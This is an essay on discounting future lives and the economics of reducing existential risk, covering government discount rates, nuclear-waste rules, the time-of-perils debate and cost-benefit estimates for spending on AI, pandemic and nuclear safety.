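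Democratic preference is another possible reason to discount future lives. If voters care more about the next ten years than the next thousand, a government that represents them arguably should too. But voters may care far too much about the present. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites an analysis of many experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average. At that rate, a life in ten years would count for 6% of a life today, and few schools would be worth building. Most such experiments also ask people to choose between earlier and later rewards for themselves, not between other people's lives.

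Parfit distinguished what a government may do against its citizens' wishes from what those citizens should want. A majority may have the right to decide how to spend its taxes, which may limit how much an official can spend on the distant future. But its vote doesn't make a later death less bad, and the people who would suffer later can't vote, so the majority's preference is no reason to think voters are right to neglect the distant future.

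### Whether fear of extinction makes people less willing to prevent it

Growiec and Prettner argue that warnings about extinction could be self-defeating. In their model, each period carries a constant risk m that any given person dies, whatever their age, and a constant risk M that humanity goes extinct. Nobody has any other reason to discount the future. A completely selfish person multiplies the value of each later period by (1 − M)(1 − m), since either event would stop them from enjoying it.

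People who care about their descendants as much as themselves can be more patient. If births replace deaths and the family stays the same size, someone will be there to enjoy a benefit even after the person who saved for it has died. The risk of individual death then drops out of the annual discount factor, leaving 1 − M, where M is the yearly risk of extinction. That risk remains because extinction would kill the descendants too. A benefit 50 years away keeps 95% of its value if people believe the extinction risk is 0.1% a year, but only 36% if they believe it is 2%.

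Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who become more afraid of extinction will become less willing to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. The one exception they allow is that people might support a measure they believed would work, because they would then lower their estimate of the risk. However, Growiec and Prettner treat the extinction risk as fixed, and the people in their model never choose whether to pay to reduce it.

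That exception covers the most important case. A homeowner who expects a flood has less reason to redecorate but more reason to buy sandbags. Similarly, someone who fears extinction might stop saving for a pension and still support a ban on dangerous AI. The model better explains why people who feel helpless do nothing, although Growiec and Prettner do not test it on real people. It also assumes that the danger never passes, in which case preventing one disaster is worth less because another may soon follow.

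### The rates in force in the United States and Britain

American agencies judge new regulations under Circular A-4. The 2003 version uses two discount rates, 3% and 7%, the higher reflecting returns on private investment. In 2023 the Biden administration replaced them with 2%. The White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024) defended the change with the example of vaccination against a virus that causes cervical cancer, where $4,500 of benefits in 40 years count for about $300 today at 7% and about $2,000 at 2%.

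The government rescinded the 2023 version of Circular A-4 in January 2025, and the 2003 version is in force again (Cordes 2026, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*). At its two discount rates, a benefit a century from now counts for 5% or 0.1% as much as the same benefit today. Its guidance is that agencies might also try a lower but positive rate when a rule affects later generations.

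Britain has moved in the opposite direction. HM Treasury announced on 4 September 2026 that it would cut its discount rate (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026). The headline rate is now 3%, down from 3.5% (University of York, 2026), and HM Treasury updated its appraisal manual to match on 28 October.

Freeman and Groom had recommended 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% up to year 75 and 2.25% up to year 125. Their rates fall because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow. Suppose 1% and 5% are equally likely to be the right rate. £1 received in 200 years is worth 14p today at 1% and practically nothing at 5%. The average is 7p, which is what a constant rate of about 1.35% would give. The further ahead the benefit lies, the closer this implied rate gets to the lowest possible rate.

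The same reasoning can apply to moral doubt about the discount rate for future lives. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that the right discount rate is zero would never give a future life less than 1% of the weight of a present one. The 39 trillion births would then be worth at least 390 billion present lives. But this method has the same weakness as weighting moral theories by their probability.

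Freeman and Groom also recommend a lower rate of 1.5%, falling to 0.75%, for projects that help most when society is in serious trouble, such as pandemic preparedness. On their figures, £1 of benefit a century from now would count for about 34p if it came from such a project and 8p if it came from an ordinary one. Some measures to prevent an AI catastrophe might qualify for the lower rate.

But little of this applies to long-run survival. Since 2018, HM Treasury has limited its calculations to 125 years, one 2,400th of 300,000 years. Freeman and Groom want officials to analyse welfare directly for longer projects instead of applying a standard discount rate. They also think discounting handles irreversible events such as extinction or lock-in poorly, though they are discussing the environment and may mean the extinction of other species. They prefer methods that put a value on keeping options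 open.

### Nuclear waste and the next million years

Governments have nevertheless written rules for people who will live hundreds of thousands of years from now. Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for that long, and in 1987 the US Congress chose Yucca Mountain, a ridge in the Nevada desert, as the only site to study for burying it. In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited the radiation that anyone living nearby could receive from the waste to 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years. Americans receive about 300 millirem a year from natural sources.

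Nevada and several environmental groups sued. Congress had told the EPA to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, which had found no scientific reason to stop at 10,000 years. The containers would corrode slowly, so the highest doses could come much later. The academy thought the geology was predictable for about a million years. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year cut-off. The EPA's revised rule of 2008 kept the limit of 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 100 millirem for the period from then up to a million years.

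The later limit is nearly seven times looser, partly because predictions become less certain. But 100 millirem is also today's general limit on public exposure from a licensed nuclear site. The rule therefore protects someone in the year 500,000 to a standard that regulators accept for people now. At a discount rate of 3%, preventing the death of everyone on Earth in 10,000 years would not be worth one cent today, so no cost-benefit analysis at that rate could have justified the rule. The EPA avoided this problem by limiting the dose instead of putting a price on future deaths.

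To apply the limits, engineers must model an imaginary person who lives about 18 kilometres from the waste, eats as the area's residents do today and drinks two litres of local well water a day. They must allow for earthquakes, volcanoes, corrosion and changes in climate, but assume that society, human biology and technology stay as they are now. Nobody believes these things will stay the same, but the calculation would be impossible without some such assumption.

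The repository never opened. Nevada opposed it, the Obama administration tried to withdraw the licence application in 2010, and Congress stopped funding the project soon after. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico has taken waste from nuclear weapons programmes since 1999 under a 10,000-year standard. It leaked radiation after 15 years, when a drum burst because workers elsewhere had packed it with the wrong kind of cat litter. Politics and human error caused problems at both sites within decades, long before geological changes could have.

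These rules show that governments can take people in the distant future into account. A legislature, a regulator and a court all accepted that people a million years away deserve protection, and none of them asked for a discount rate. But the waste is an unusually easy hazard to plan for, because it already exists, it decays at known rates, and deep rock can contain it without upkeep. People also had their own reasons to want a disposal site, so the long horizon only added conditions to that project.

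Nuclear waste rules protect whoever lives near the site in the future, but do nothing to ensure that anyone will. They support the view that being born later doesn't weaken a person's claim to safety, but not the separate view that it would be a loss if later generations never existed.

A government could still write similar rules for AI by limiting the risk of extinction that a developer may impose, whatever the benefits and however distant the victims. It would not need a discount rate, but it would need a way to check that a system's risk was below the limit. Engineers can estimate how fast a metal container will corrode, but forecasters' estimates of the risk from AI still differ more than a hundredfold.

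## How much of the long future a safer century secures

The laboratory scheme discussed earlier cuts this year's extinction risk by one in a million. It makes 39 million future lives possible only if humanity would otherwise last another 300,000 years. But preventing extinction this year doesn't prevent it in 2300 or 5000, so the scheme protects less of the future if later centuries are also dangerous.

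| Extinction risk in each later century | Chance of lasting 300,000 years | Future lives the scheme makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Practically zero | 58,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10 trillion | 1.3 million |
| 0.1% | 5% | 12 million |
| Zero | Certain | 39 million |

Two officials could therefore agree about this year's danger but differ by a factor of almost 700 on how many future lives the scheme makes possible. Even the lowest estimate is about seven times the 8,000 present lives the scheme saves, though that comparison matters only to someone who thinks adding happy people makes the world better.

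### The same risk in every century

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* turns this into a general result, which is awkward for longtermists who think humanity is in great danger. Suppose every century that humanity survives is worth v, and every century carries the same extinction risk r. Multiplying the value of each century by the chance that humanity survives it gives the expected value of the future:

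V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a policy removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks as they are. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus V for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. The policy is therefore worth

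f × r × v/r = f × v

The size of the risk cancels out because when the risk is higher, a policy can remove more of it, but there is less of a future to save. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth the same as halving a 2% risk, which is half a century's worth of value. Even a policy that removed all of this century's risk would gain only one century's worth.

Halving a 20% risk may be much harder than halving a 2% risk, so it might be fairer to compare cuts of the same number of percentage points. That comparison is worse for the pessimist, because a cut of one percentage point gains half a century if the risk is 2% per century, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20%.

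Thorstad also tests more generous assumptions. If each century is worth more than the last, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk gains only half the value of a present-day century. A policy that removed a tenth of the risk in every future century would gain five-ninths of a century's value. Removing nine-tenths of the risk in every century would gain the value of 45 centuries, but nobody has proposed a policy that could do this.

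The mathematics is correct, so the result can fail only if its assumptions are wrong. Even if it holds, reducing extinction risk can still be worth the money, because a century of human life is worth a great deal. Thorstad accepts that some safety measures may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today. He disputes the claim that such measures are astronomically more valuable than fighting poverty or disease. Longtermists often support that claim by saying that the danger is very high, but this weakens their case unless the danger will later fall.

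### If the danger passes

The time of perils hypothesis is that extinction risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. The astronomer Carl Sagan used the phrase "time of perils" for the stage at which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to limit that power.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% this century and zero for the 3,000 centuries after that. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point then gives humanity an extra 1% chance of 3,000 centuries, which is worth 30 centuries on average. If the risk stayed at 20% in every later century, the same cut would be worth a twentieth of a century, 600 times less.

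The danger also has to pass quickly. The next table uses Thorstad's figures for a policy that removes a tenth of this century's 20% risk. It shows how many centuries' worth of value the policy gains, depending on how long the 20% risk lasts and how high the risk is afterwards.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
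| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

These figures count the future without any end date. Stopping at 300,000 years would reduce the 160 to about 41.

If longtermists think the present danger to humanity is very high, their case for reducing it depends on the danger ending soon and a long future being likely afterwards. Suppose someone faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend but can expect a long life after that. They should do almost anything to survive until Monday. If the same daily danger will last all year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do this weekend, and it makes more sense to enjoy the time they have.

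### Reasons to expect safety later

The most familiar reason to expect the risk to fall is that people may settle other planets. An asteroid that hit Earth would not also hit a settlement on Mars. But on Ord's estimates, natural hazards are a tiny part of the danger. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists", or that people who made a pathogen capable of killing everyone on Earth would be unable to get it to Mars.

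Colonies many light years apart would be much safer, since news of a disaster could arrive long before the disaster did, but establishing them would take thousands of years. Humanity has about a 60% chance of surviving 50 centuries if the risk is 1% per century, but only about a 1 in 70,000 chance if it is 20%. Space settlement is therefore a reasonable hope if the present danger is modest, but little help if it is extreme.

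A comment on the forum post *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggests that 10<sup>20</sup> people should be harder to wipe out than 10<sup>10</sup>. This is right for dangers that strike people separately, but much less reassuring for a pathogen or an AI system that can copy itself and spread wherever people go.

Wiser institutions might also reduce the risk. Ord hopes that humanity will mature, becoming more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad replies that this would not reduce the risk by nearly enough. If a country with 5% of the world's population began to act for everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect, so it might care up to twenty times as much about preventing extinction. But humanity would have to reduce a 20% risk per century almost a thousandfold to have an even chance of lasting 300,000 years. Governments could also appoint commissioners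 or citizens' assemblies to speak for future generations, but voters may reject a government much more patient than they are.

Safety would also have to last, and no generation can force its descendants to be careful. A single generation that runs a one-in-ten risk of extinction faces about as much danger as 100,000 generations would face together at one in a million each.

The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more precise argument that doesn't depend on people becoming better. As people get richer, extra consumption benefits them less, and they have more to lose by dying. In his model, a society that allocates its resources best therefore moves more and more workers and research into safety. Extinction risk may rise for a few centuries but eventually falls towards zero, much as some rich countries have cleaned up their air and rivers.

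Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but has two main objections. First, consumption causes the danger in the model, whereas most pessimists fear new technology, which would keep advancing even if consumption stopped growing. Second, real governments don't allocate resources in the best way. Every country benefits when one of them makes the world safer, so each is tempted to leave the cost to the others. The second objection seems stronger, because the model shows what a sensible world would do and gives little reason to think ours will do it.

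Advanced AI could reduce the danger much sooner. A superintelligent system that acted in humanity's interest might detect every engineered pathogen, prevent nuclear war and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival system. *High risk, low reward* sets this argument aside because it raises too many questions about AI to settle in one paper. That is a large omission, since many of the people who most fear AI also think it could end the period of danger.

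AI could also be a danger that humanity has to survive only once. Nuclear war could happen in any year for as long as the weapons exist, but if people build a superintelligence and it turns out to be safe, they may not have to take that risk again. Ending the AI risk would not be enough to secure the long future. Subtracting the AI risk of one in ten from Ord's total of one in six leaves about one in fifteen per century, and at that rate humanity would last only about 1,500 years on average. The AI would have to remove the other dangers too, and keep doing so for thousands of centuries. A system powerful enough for that might also have permanent control over humanity, which many people would consider a catastrophe in itself.

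None of these reasons makes lasting safety likely, but longtermists can reply that it doesn't have to be. If there is a 5% chance that the risk will fall to zero after this century, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point gains about 1.5 centuries in expectation. With a 10% chance, it gains about three. These gains are a small part of the 30 centuries the cut would gain if safety were certain, but 30 to 60 times what it would gain if the danger were certain to continue.

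This is a good reply to anyone who treats constant risk as a fact, but the 5% is a guess. If the chance of lasting safety were 0.5%, the cut would be worth only about four times as much as under constant risk. If it were one in a million, the difference would be negligible over 300,000 years. Longtermists who count billions of years or whole galaxies can get enormous totals even from a one-in-a-million chance, but the case then depends on a very unlikely outcome.

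### Errors in published estimates

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that longtermists have overestimated the benefits of safety in several well-known calculations. In 2013 Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years, or about 10<sup>16</sup> lives. He concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives.

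This is true only of the cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time in those billion years. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk in every century below about two in a million. People alive now can reduce the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few, but have very little control over the ten million centuries after that. A seemingly tiny cut in cumulative risk may therefore require a very large and permanent improvement in safety.

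Some estimates also ignore background risk, the danger from everything a policy doesn't address. For example, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. The programme would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved under the middle of their three estimates of the biological danger. That is lower than Thorstad's figure of about $100 for the best global health charities.

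But people who survive a pandemic can still die in a nuclear war. With a total extinction risk of 20% per century, Thorstad finds that the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000 per year of life. If the programme reduces biological risk only in this century, instead of every century, the cost rises again, to between $35,000 and $100,000.

This correction is right in principle, but the final figures combine a low estimate of biological risk with a high estimate of total risk, and few people hold both views. If the same formula uses Ord's estimates for both engineered pandemics (1 in 30) and total risk, the programme costs about $125 per year of life saved, close to the figure for the best health charities. This excludes any benefit from preventing smaller pandemics.

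The third mistake is to assume that the population will stay near the maximum the Earth can support. Women had an average of more than five children in 1965 and have about 2.3 now. In a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, the average settles at 1.66, below the two or so needed to replace each generation. At that rate, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, and the laboratory scheme would make at most about 30,000 future lives possible, compared with 39 million at today's birth rate.

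In that projection humanity gradually dies out without any catastrophe, so anyone who believes it should regard low birth rates as a threat to long-run survival. Thorstad points out that raising the birth rate could then matter at least as much as preventing catastrophes. But the projection extends a few decades of falling fertility over thousands of years. Groups that have more children might become the majority, although their descendants often adopt the smaller family sizes around them. Nobody can know what people will want in the year 5000, so although the projection is a good reason to doubt the 39 trillion figure, it doesn't justify replacing it with 30 billion.

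### Whether the effects last

Even if the future is long, the effects of what people do now may not last. Tarsney tests this in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. Spending it on public health in poor countries yields about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on preventing extinction slightly raises the chance that humanity will survive the next thousand years, and the benefit lasts until a later event cancels it. That event could be another catastrophe that kills everyone, or the rise of another civilisation that would have taken humanity's place if humans had died out.

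Tarsney deliberately chooses assumptions unfavorable to longtermists. He supposes that if everyone on Earth worked only on survival for a thousand years, they would raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of all the hours people will work in that time, so it would raise the chance of survival by one in 50 trillion.

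If humanity starts to settle other stars in a thousand years, spreading at a tenth of the speed of light, preventing extinction is the better use of the money as long as the yearly chance of a cancelling event is below about 1 in 7,400. If humanity stays on Earth, that chance must be below about 1 in 83 million, a condition much less likely to hold. The limit for space settlement also depends on how fast people spread. If each colony needs a thousand years to fill up before anyone wants to move on, as Thorstad supposes, the limit tightens to about 1 in 69,000.

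The benefits can matter even if they don't last for billions of years. In the space model, if cancelling events have a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, the benefit per year peaks about 300,000 years from now, and nearly all of the total benefit arrives within one or two million years.

The model can also be applied to a future in which humanity stays on Earth. If nothing cancels the benefit and we count only the next 300,000 years, the million dollars does more good on survival than on public health if it cuts extinction risk by more than about 1 in 180 billion. Tarsney's low estimate falls far short of that threshold. But Greaves and MacAskill's guess about AI safety works out at roughly 1 in 100 million for each million dollars, about 1,800 times the threshold. With that guess, the money would do about three times as much good as public health spending even if the risk stayed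 at 20% in every century. So over this period, how much a million dollars reduces the risk matters more than whether the danger passes, and there is hardly any evidence about the size of that reduction.

Accounting for uncertainty strengthens the case for longtermism. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity will settle space, and then a one-in-a-thousand chance that cancelling events are as rare as one in a million per year, preventing extinction is at least 47 times better in expectation than public health. Tarsney concludes that the case holds for anyone willing to maximise expected value, but he worries that it may depend on tiny chances of enormous benefits, which again raises the problem of fanaticism.

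Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, is more sceptical and thinks nobody can be justified in believing that anything they do now will have more than a negligible good effect a billion years from now. For a donation today to create a trillion happy lives that far ahead, an unbroken chain of events has to connect them. If the chain has a 50% chance of breaking every century, the chance that it lasts a billion years is less than one in a number with a million digits. Even if it has only a 1% chance of breaking every million years, its chance of lasting that long is about 1 in 23,000.

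This is convincing for a billion years, but 300,000 years is over 3,000 times shorter. The chain would have a 99.7% chance of lasting that long if it had a 1% chance of breaking every million years, though still practically no chance if it had a 50% chance of breaking every century. Schwitzgebel supports planning for the next thousand years and thinks people should ignore the future beyond some later point, perhaps ten thousand years away or ten million. His argument therefore leaves open whether the next few hundred thousand years should affect decisions now.

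He also argues that if the universe lasts forever, every action may have infinitely many good and bad effects, and nobody can add these up to decide which action is better. This is a problem for longtermists who set no limit on the future, but not for someone who counts only the next 300,000 years.

### Knowing which actions help

Lasting effects are useful only if people can tell in advance whether they will be good. Philosophers call the inability to tell "cluelessness". For example, a driver who takes one road instead of another might run over the future founder of a world government, or the founder's chief opponent, and that government might have been bad.

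Tarsney thinks ignorance is a much bigger obstacle than lack of power. An ordinary person who knew the odds of every outcome could write a book telling world leaders exactly what to do, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to convince them. But experts' forecasts about politics and economics get much closer to chance only five years out, and nobody has a good collection of forecasts that looked more than a century ahead.

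Schwitzgebel shows how easy it is to invent stories that favour the opposite policy. In one, a nuclear war has a 5% chance of killing everyone, but frightens the survivors into cutting extinction risk from 2% to 1.9% per century for the next 10,000 years. Even counting the 5% risk, the war would raise humanity's chance of lasting those 10,000 years from 13.3% to 14.0%. In another, humanity is almost certain to destroy itself within 10,000 years and will ruin the planet for dolphins when it does, so it would be better for people to stop having children now. He recommends neither course, but he thinks the longtermist's story about the next billion years has no better support than these.

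The nuclear story is less plausible than the case for preventing a war. The deaths in a war are close to certain, while the story depends on fear keeping people careful for 10,000 years, which has no precedent. Even so, the comparison shows that officials should distrust any argument for accepting a large, certain harm now in return for a small improvement over thousands of years.

Cluelessness is also a problem for ordinary safety work. A system that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it, and Ord thinks people are more likely to misuse such a system than to need it. Similarly, a company could release an AI system too early because a safety method has made it more reliable. Thorstad adds that if experts overlooked at least three important factors in their calculations, they have probably overlooked others.

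The problem is less serious when an action's main effect comes soon. There are good reasons to think that a ban on making smallpox in private laboratories makes a pandemic less likely this decade, which also helps long-run survival, even though nobody can predict how the ban will affect politics in the year 9000.

### Whether extinction is an exception

Many longtermists think that preventing extinction escapes these objections. A change makes a lasting difference only if it persists and would not have happened later anyway. Most reforms fail one of these tests. If a government introduces a new legal right in 2027, a later government may abolish it, or might have introduced the same right in 2060 anyway. But if humanity dies out, nobody can bring it back later. Tarsney therefore thinks that preventing extinction may do more good than reforming institutions or changing people's values. Even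 Schwitzgebel concedes that if someone could destroy the Earth completely, it would be reasonable to expect the next billion years to go worse as a result.

Extinction is permanent, but a government that prevents it this century secures a long future only if people also survive later centuries. This is why it matters so much whether we live in a "time of perils", a period of high extinction risk that will be followed by much lower risk.

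In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill also questions whether human extinction would leave the future without civilisation. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at around 50%. If those civilisations would be as good as humanity's, preventing extinction might be worth about 75% less than it seems.

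The possibility that another civilisation would replace ours matters much less over 300,000 years than over the hundreds of millions of years MacAskill has in mind, during which the Earth will remain habitable. Tarsney thinks it safe to assume that the chance of a replacement appearing is at most one in a million per year. Even at that rate, the chance of one appearing within 300,000 years would be only about one in four. And someone who values humanity for itself, as Frick does, would not accept another species' civilisation as a substitute.

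Humanity might also survive for a long time without its survival remaining valuable. If civilisations drift at random between good and terrible periods, keeping one going might do no good on average. Tarsney takes this worry seriously, but thinks it would be a strange coincidence if the good and the bad cancelled out almost exactly.

The exception for extinction does not clearly cover an AI takeover. AI systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build their own civilisation, so the future would not be empty. Someone who thinks a takeover would be bad in the long run must therefore believe that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. Forethought points out that if people can judge that, it is hard to see why they could not judge whether the future would go better under one human government than another. Longtermists who say that only extinction has predictable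 effects on the distant future can't give an AI takeover the same priority as extinction, unless they expect it to leave no civilisation.

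## The case for reducing AI risk that counts only people alive today

If an AI catastrophe is likely enough in the next decade or two, preventing it could be worth a great deal to people alive today, whether or not humanity survives to the year 100,000.

The blogger Scott Alexander urged effective altruists to make this case in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). He complained that discussions of AI often began by asking people to value their descendants in the year 30,000 as much as themselves, although AI might kill "you and everyone you know". He thought people who care about the far future would rarely disagree in practice with people who think carefully about the next hundred years.

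Gowers used the same reasoning in October 2026 to explain why he had joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which the Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman had just set up. Gowers didn't know how worried to be about AI, and until recently had worried more about climate change. But he thought the work worth doing if it could cut extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points, which would save over eight million people alive today in expectation.

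The arithmetic is right, but it depends on mathematicians achieving the assumed reduction in risk, and Gowers doesn't estimate how likely that is. Tsimerman himself thinks an international treaty would do far more. A government would also need to know how much the reduction would cost.

### A package for nuclear war, pandemics and AI

Governments often use cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's costs with its benefits in money. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley's chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), applies it to catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. They start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the risk is the same in every decade, these figures imply a 1.85% chance of such a catastrophe in the next ten years.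 The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

This probably overstates the danger from AI somewhat, because Ord's 10% includes takeovers that leave people alive. But the rest of the calculation depends on how much a policy reduces the risk, not directly on the total risk. Shulman and Thornley estimate that their proposed package of measures for the United States would cost $319.6 billion over ten years, which they round up to "less than $400 billion".

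| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, protective equipment and other pandemic defences from the Biden administration's 2023 budget | $176.4 billion |
| Monitoring water and sewage across the country for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Reducing the risk of nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | Up to $10 billion |

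To put a price on the benefits, they use the value of a statistical life, the sum people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected life saved. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, for example, the value of a statistical life is $7 million. The calculation has four steps:

1. The package cuts the chance of a catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. Since the catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
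2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year, as if every benefit came at the end of the decade, reduces this to $646 billion.

The package therefore passes the test with about $250 billion to spare. It passes even without counting later generations, because about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025, and 80% of the benefit is $517 billion.

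Most of these assumptions are cautious. The calculation leaves out everyone who isn't American and every catastrophe that kills fewer than five billion people. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the cut in risk. With that figure, a 3% discount rate and the Department of Transportation's main value of $11.8 million per life, the benefits come to more than 20 times the cost.

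The cut of 0.1 percentage points, however, is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine an enormous number of worlds like ours, differing in all the ways we are uncertain about, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but the thought experiment restates the estimate without giving evidence for it. There isn't much room for error, because on the cautious assumptions the package fails if it cuts the risk by less than about 0.06 points.

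The pandemic measures can also be justified without relying on this judgement. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and there has been about one pandemic that bad per century. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth up to $32 billion a year, and the measures would cost about $30 billion.

Nothing similar supports the AI measures, which make up only about 3% of the cost. Someone could accept the whole calculation and still think the AI money would achieve nothing. But the AI measures also have to achieve much less to be worthwhile. On the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion is worth spending if it cuts the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Greaves and MacAskill guess that $1 billion would cut it by at least 1 in 100,000. If that is right, and the other $9 billion worked anywhere near as well, the total reduction would be more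 than enough.

### How much to spend on AI alone

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) starts with a rough calculation for the United States. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output (GDP) per person. If the danger arrives within twenty years, spreading that sum over the period would take about 5% of GDP a year.

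He compares this with COVID-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP, mostly by cutting back on economic activity, in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of the population. Reducing AI risk could likewise cost some economic growth. Wolfers (2026), in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, argues that Americans could afford to lose some of the money they have invested in AI, since total investment in it amounts to only a year or two of GDP growth.

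Jones's model has one typical person, who cares only about their own life and faces a single risk of extinction at the end of a period of several years. Money spent on safety lowers the risk but leaves less to live on. The person should keep spending until the last dollar buys safety worth exactly as much to them as the consumption they give up. Jones writes this condition as

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

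Here s is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the risk of extinction, and η is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last term, v, is the value of the rest of the person's life, measured in years of consumption. Average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. If the risk is 1% and η is 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

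In the full model, the effectiveness of spending depends on how much is spent. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk that arrives after ten years and gives no weight to future generations. Spending can lower the risk to 0.5% at best, and spending an entire year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

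Jones also ran ten million simulations, varying assumptions such as the risk, which ranged from zero to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 33.1% of the simulations it was nothing, either because the risk was very small or because money did little to reduce it. If the other baseline assumptions are kept, the best amount falls to zero when the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or when money is one-fifth as effective.

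If the person also cares about one future generation, as large as the present population, the best level of spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

These shares are hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $136,000 and lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, so the spending would not be worthwhile.

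The problem seems to be that the model measures the value of a life in single years of consumption, while the spending lasts for ten years. Measured in ten-year periods of consumption, a life is worth 18, not 180. With that correction, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero. It becomes positive once the risk is above about 2.4%, and at 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, it is about 8% of GDP a year. Caring about one later generation raises the best level in the baseline from zero to about 3% of GDP. So with a risk of 1% and Jones's assumptions about effectiveness, whether to spend anything can depend on whether later people count.

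Those assumptions are much more pessimistic than Shulman and Thornley's. In Jones's baseline, the first $400 billion would cut the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect their package to cut it by at least 0.1 points, over 20 times as much. Their assumptions seem more realistic for early spending, because a government would normally start with the cheapest and most promising measures, and Jones's formula doesn't treat the first billion dollars as especially effective. But most of their package would be spent on pandemics, and nobody has measured how much spending reduces the risk from AI.

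In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said he couldn't give an exact figure for how much should be spent on reducing AI risk, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He suggested at least 1% of American GDP, which is over $310 billion a year. The claim that spending should be higher than it is now is much easier to defend than the 1% figure, since it would be true if spending only a few billion dollars more were worthwhile.

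Growiec and Prettner's model in *The Economics of p(doom)* also supports "really massive" spending on safety, and in some cases its typical person would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. The result differs from that of their paradox-of-doom model because people in that model cannot pay to lower the risk.

### Whether the danger is near and reducible

Arguments that count only people alive today get much weaker if the danger is further away. By 2090, the youngest people now alive would be 64, and most victims of an AI catastrophe would be people born after today. Discounting weakens the case further. At 7% a year, the $1.27 trillion benefit in Shulman and Thornley's calculation would shrink to about $43 billion if it came 50 years from now, far less than the package costs.

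Forecasts of the near-term danger vary widely. In the 2026 expert survey discussed earlier, the median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was 1% if AI progress is rapid and 0.08% if it is slow. Someone who expects slow progress should therefore find that spending nothing is best in Jones's model, at least until 2030. Someone who agrees with Hubinger that the risk of extinction within a decade is above 10% should want to spend a lot, if the money would help.

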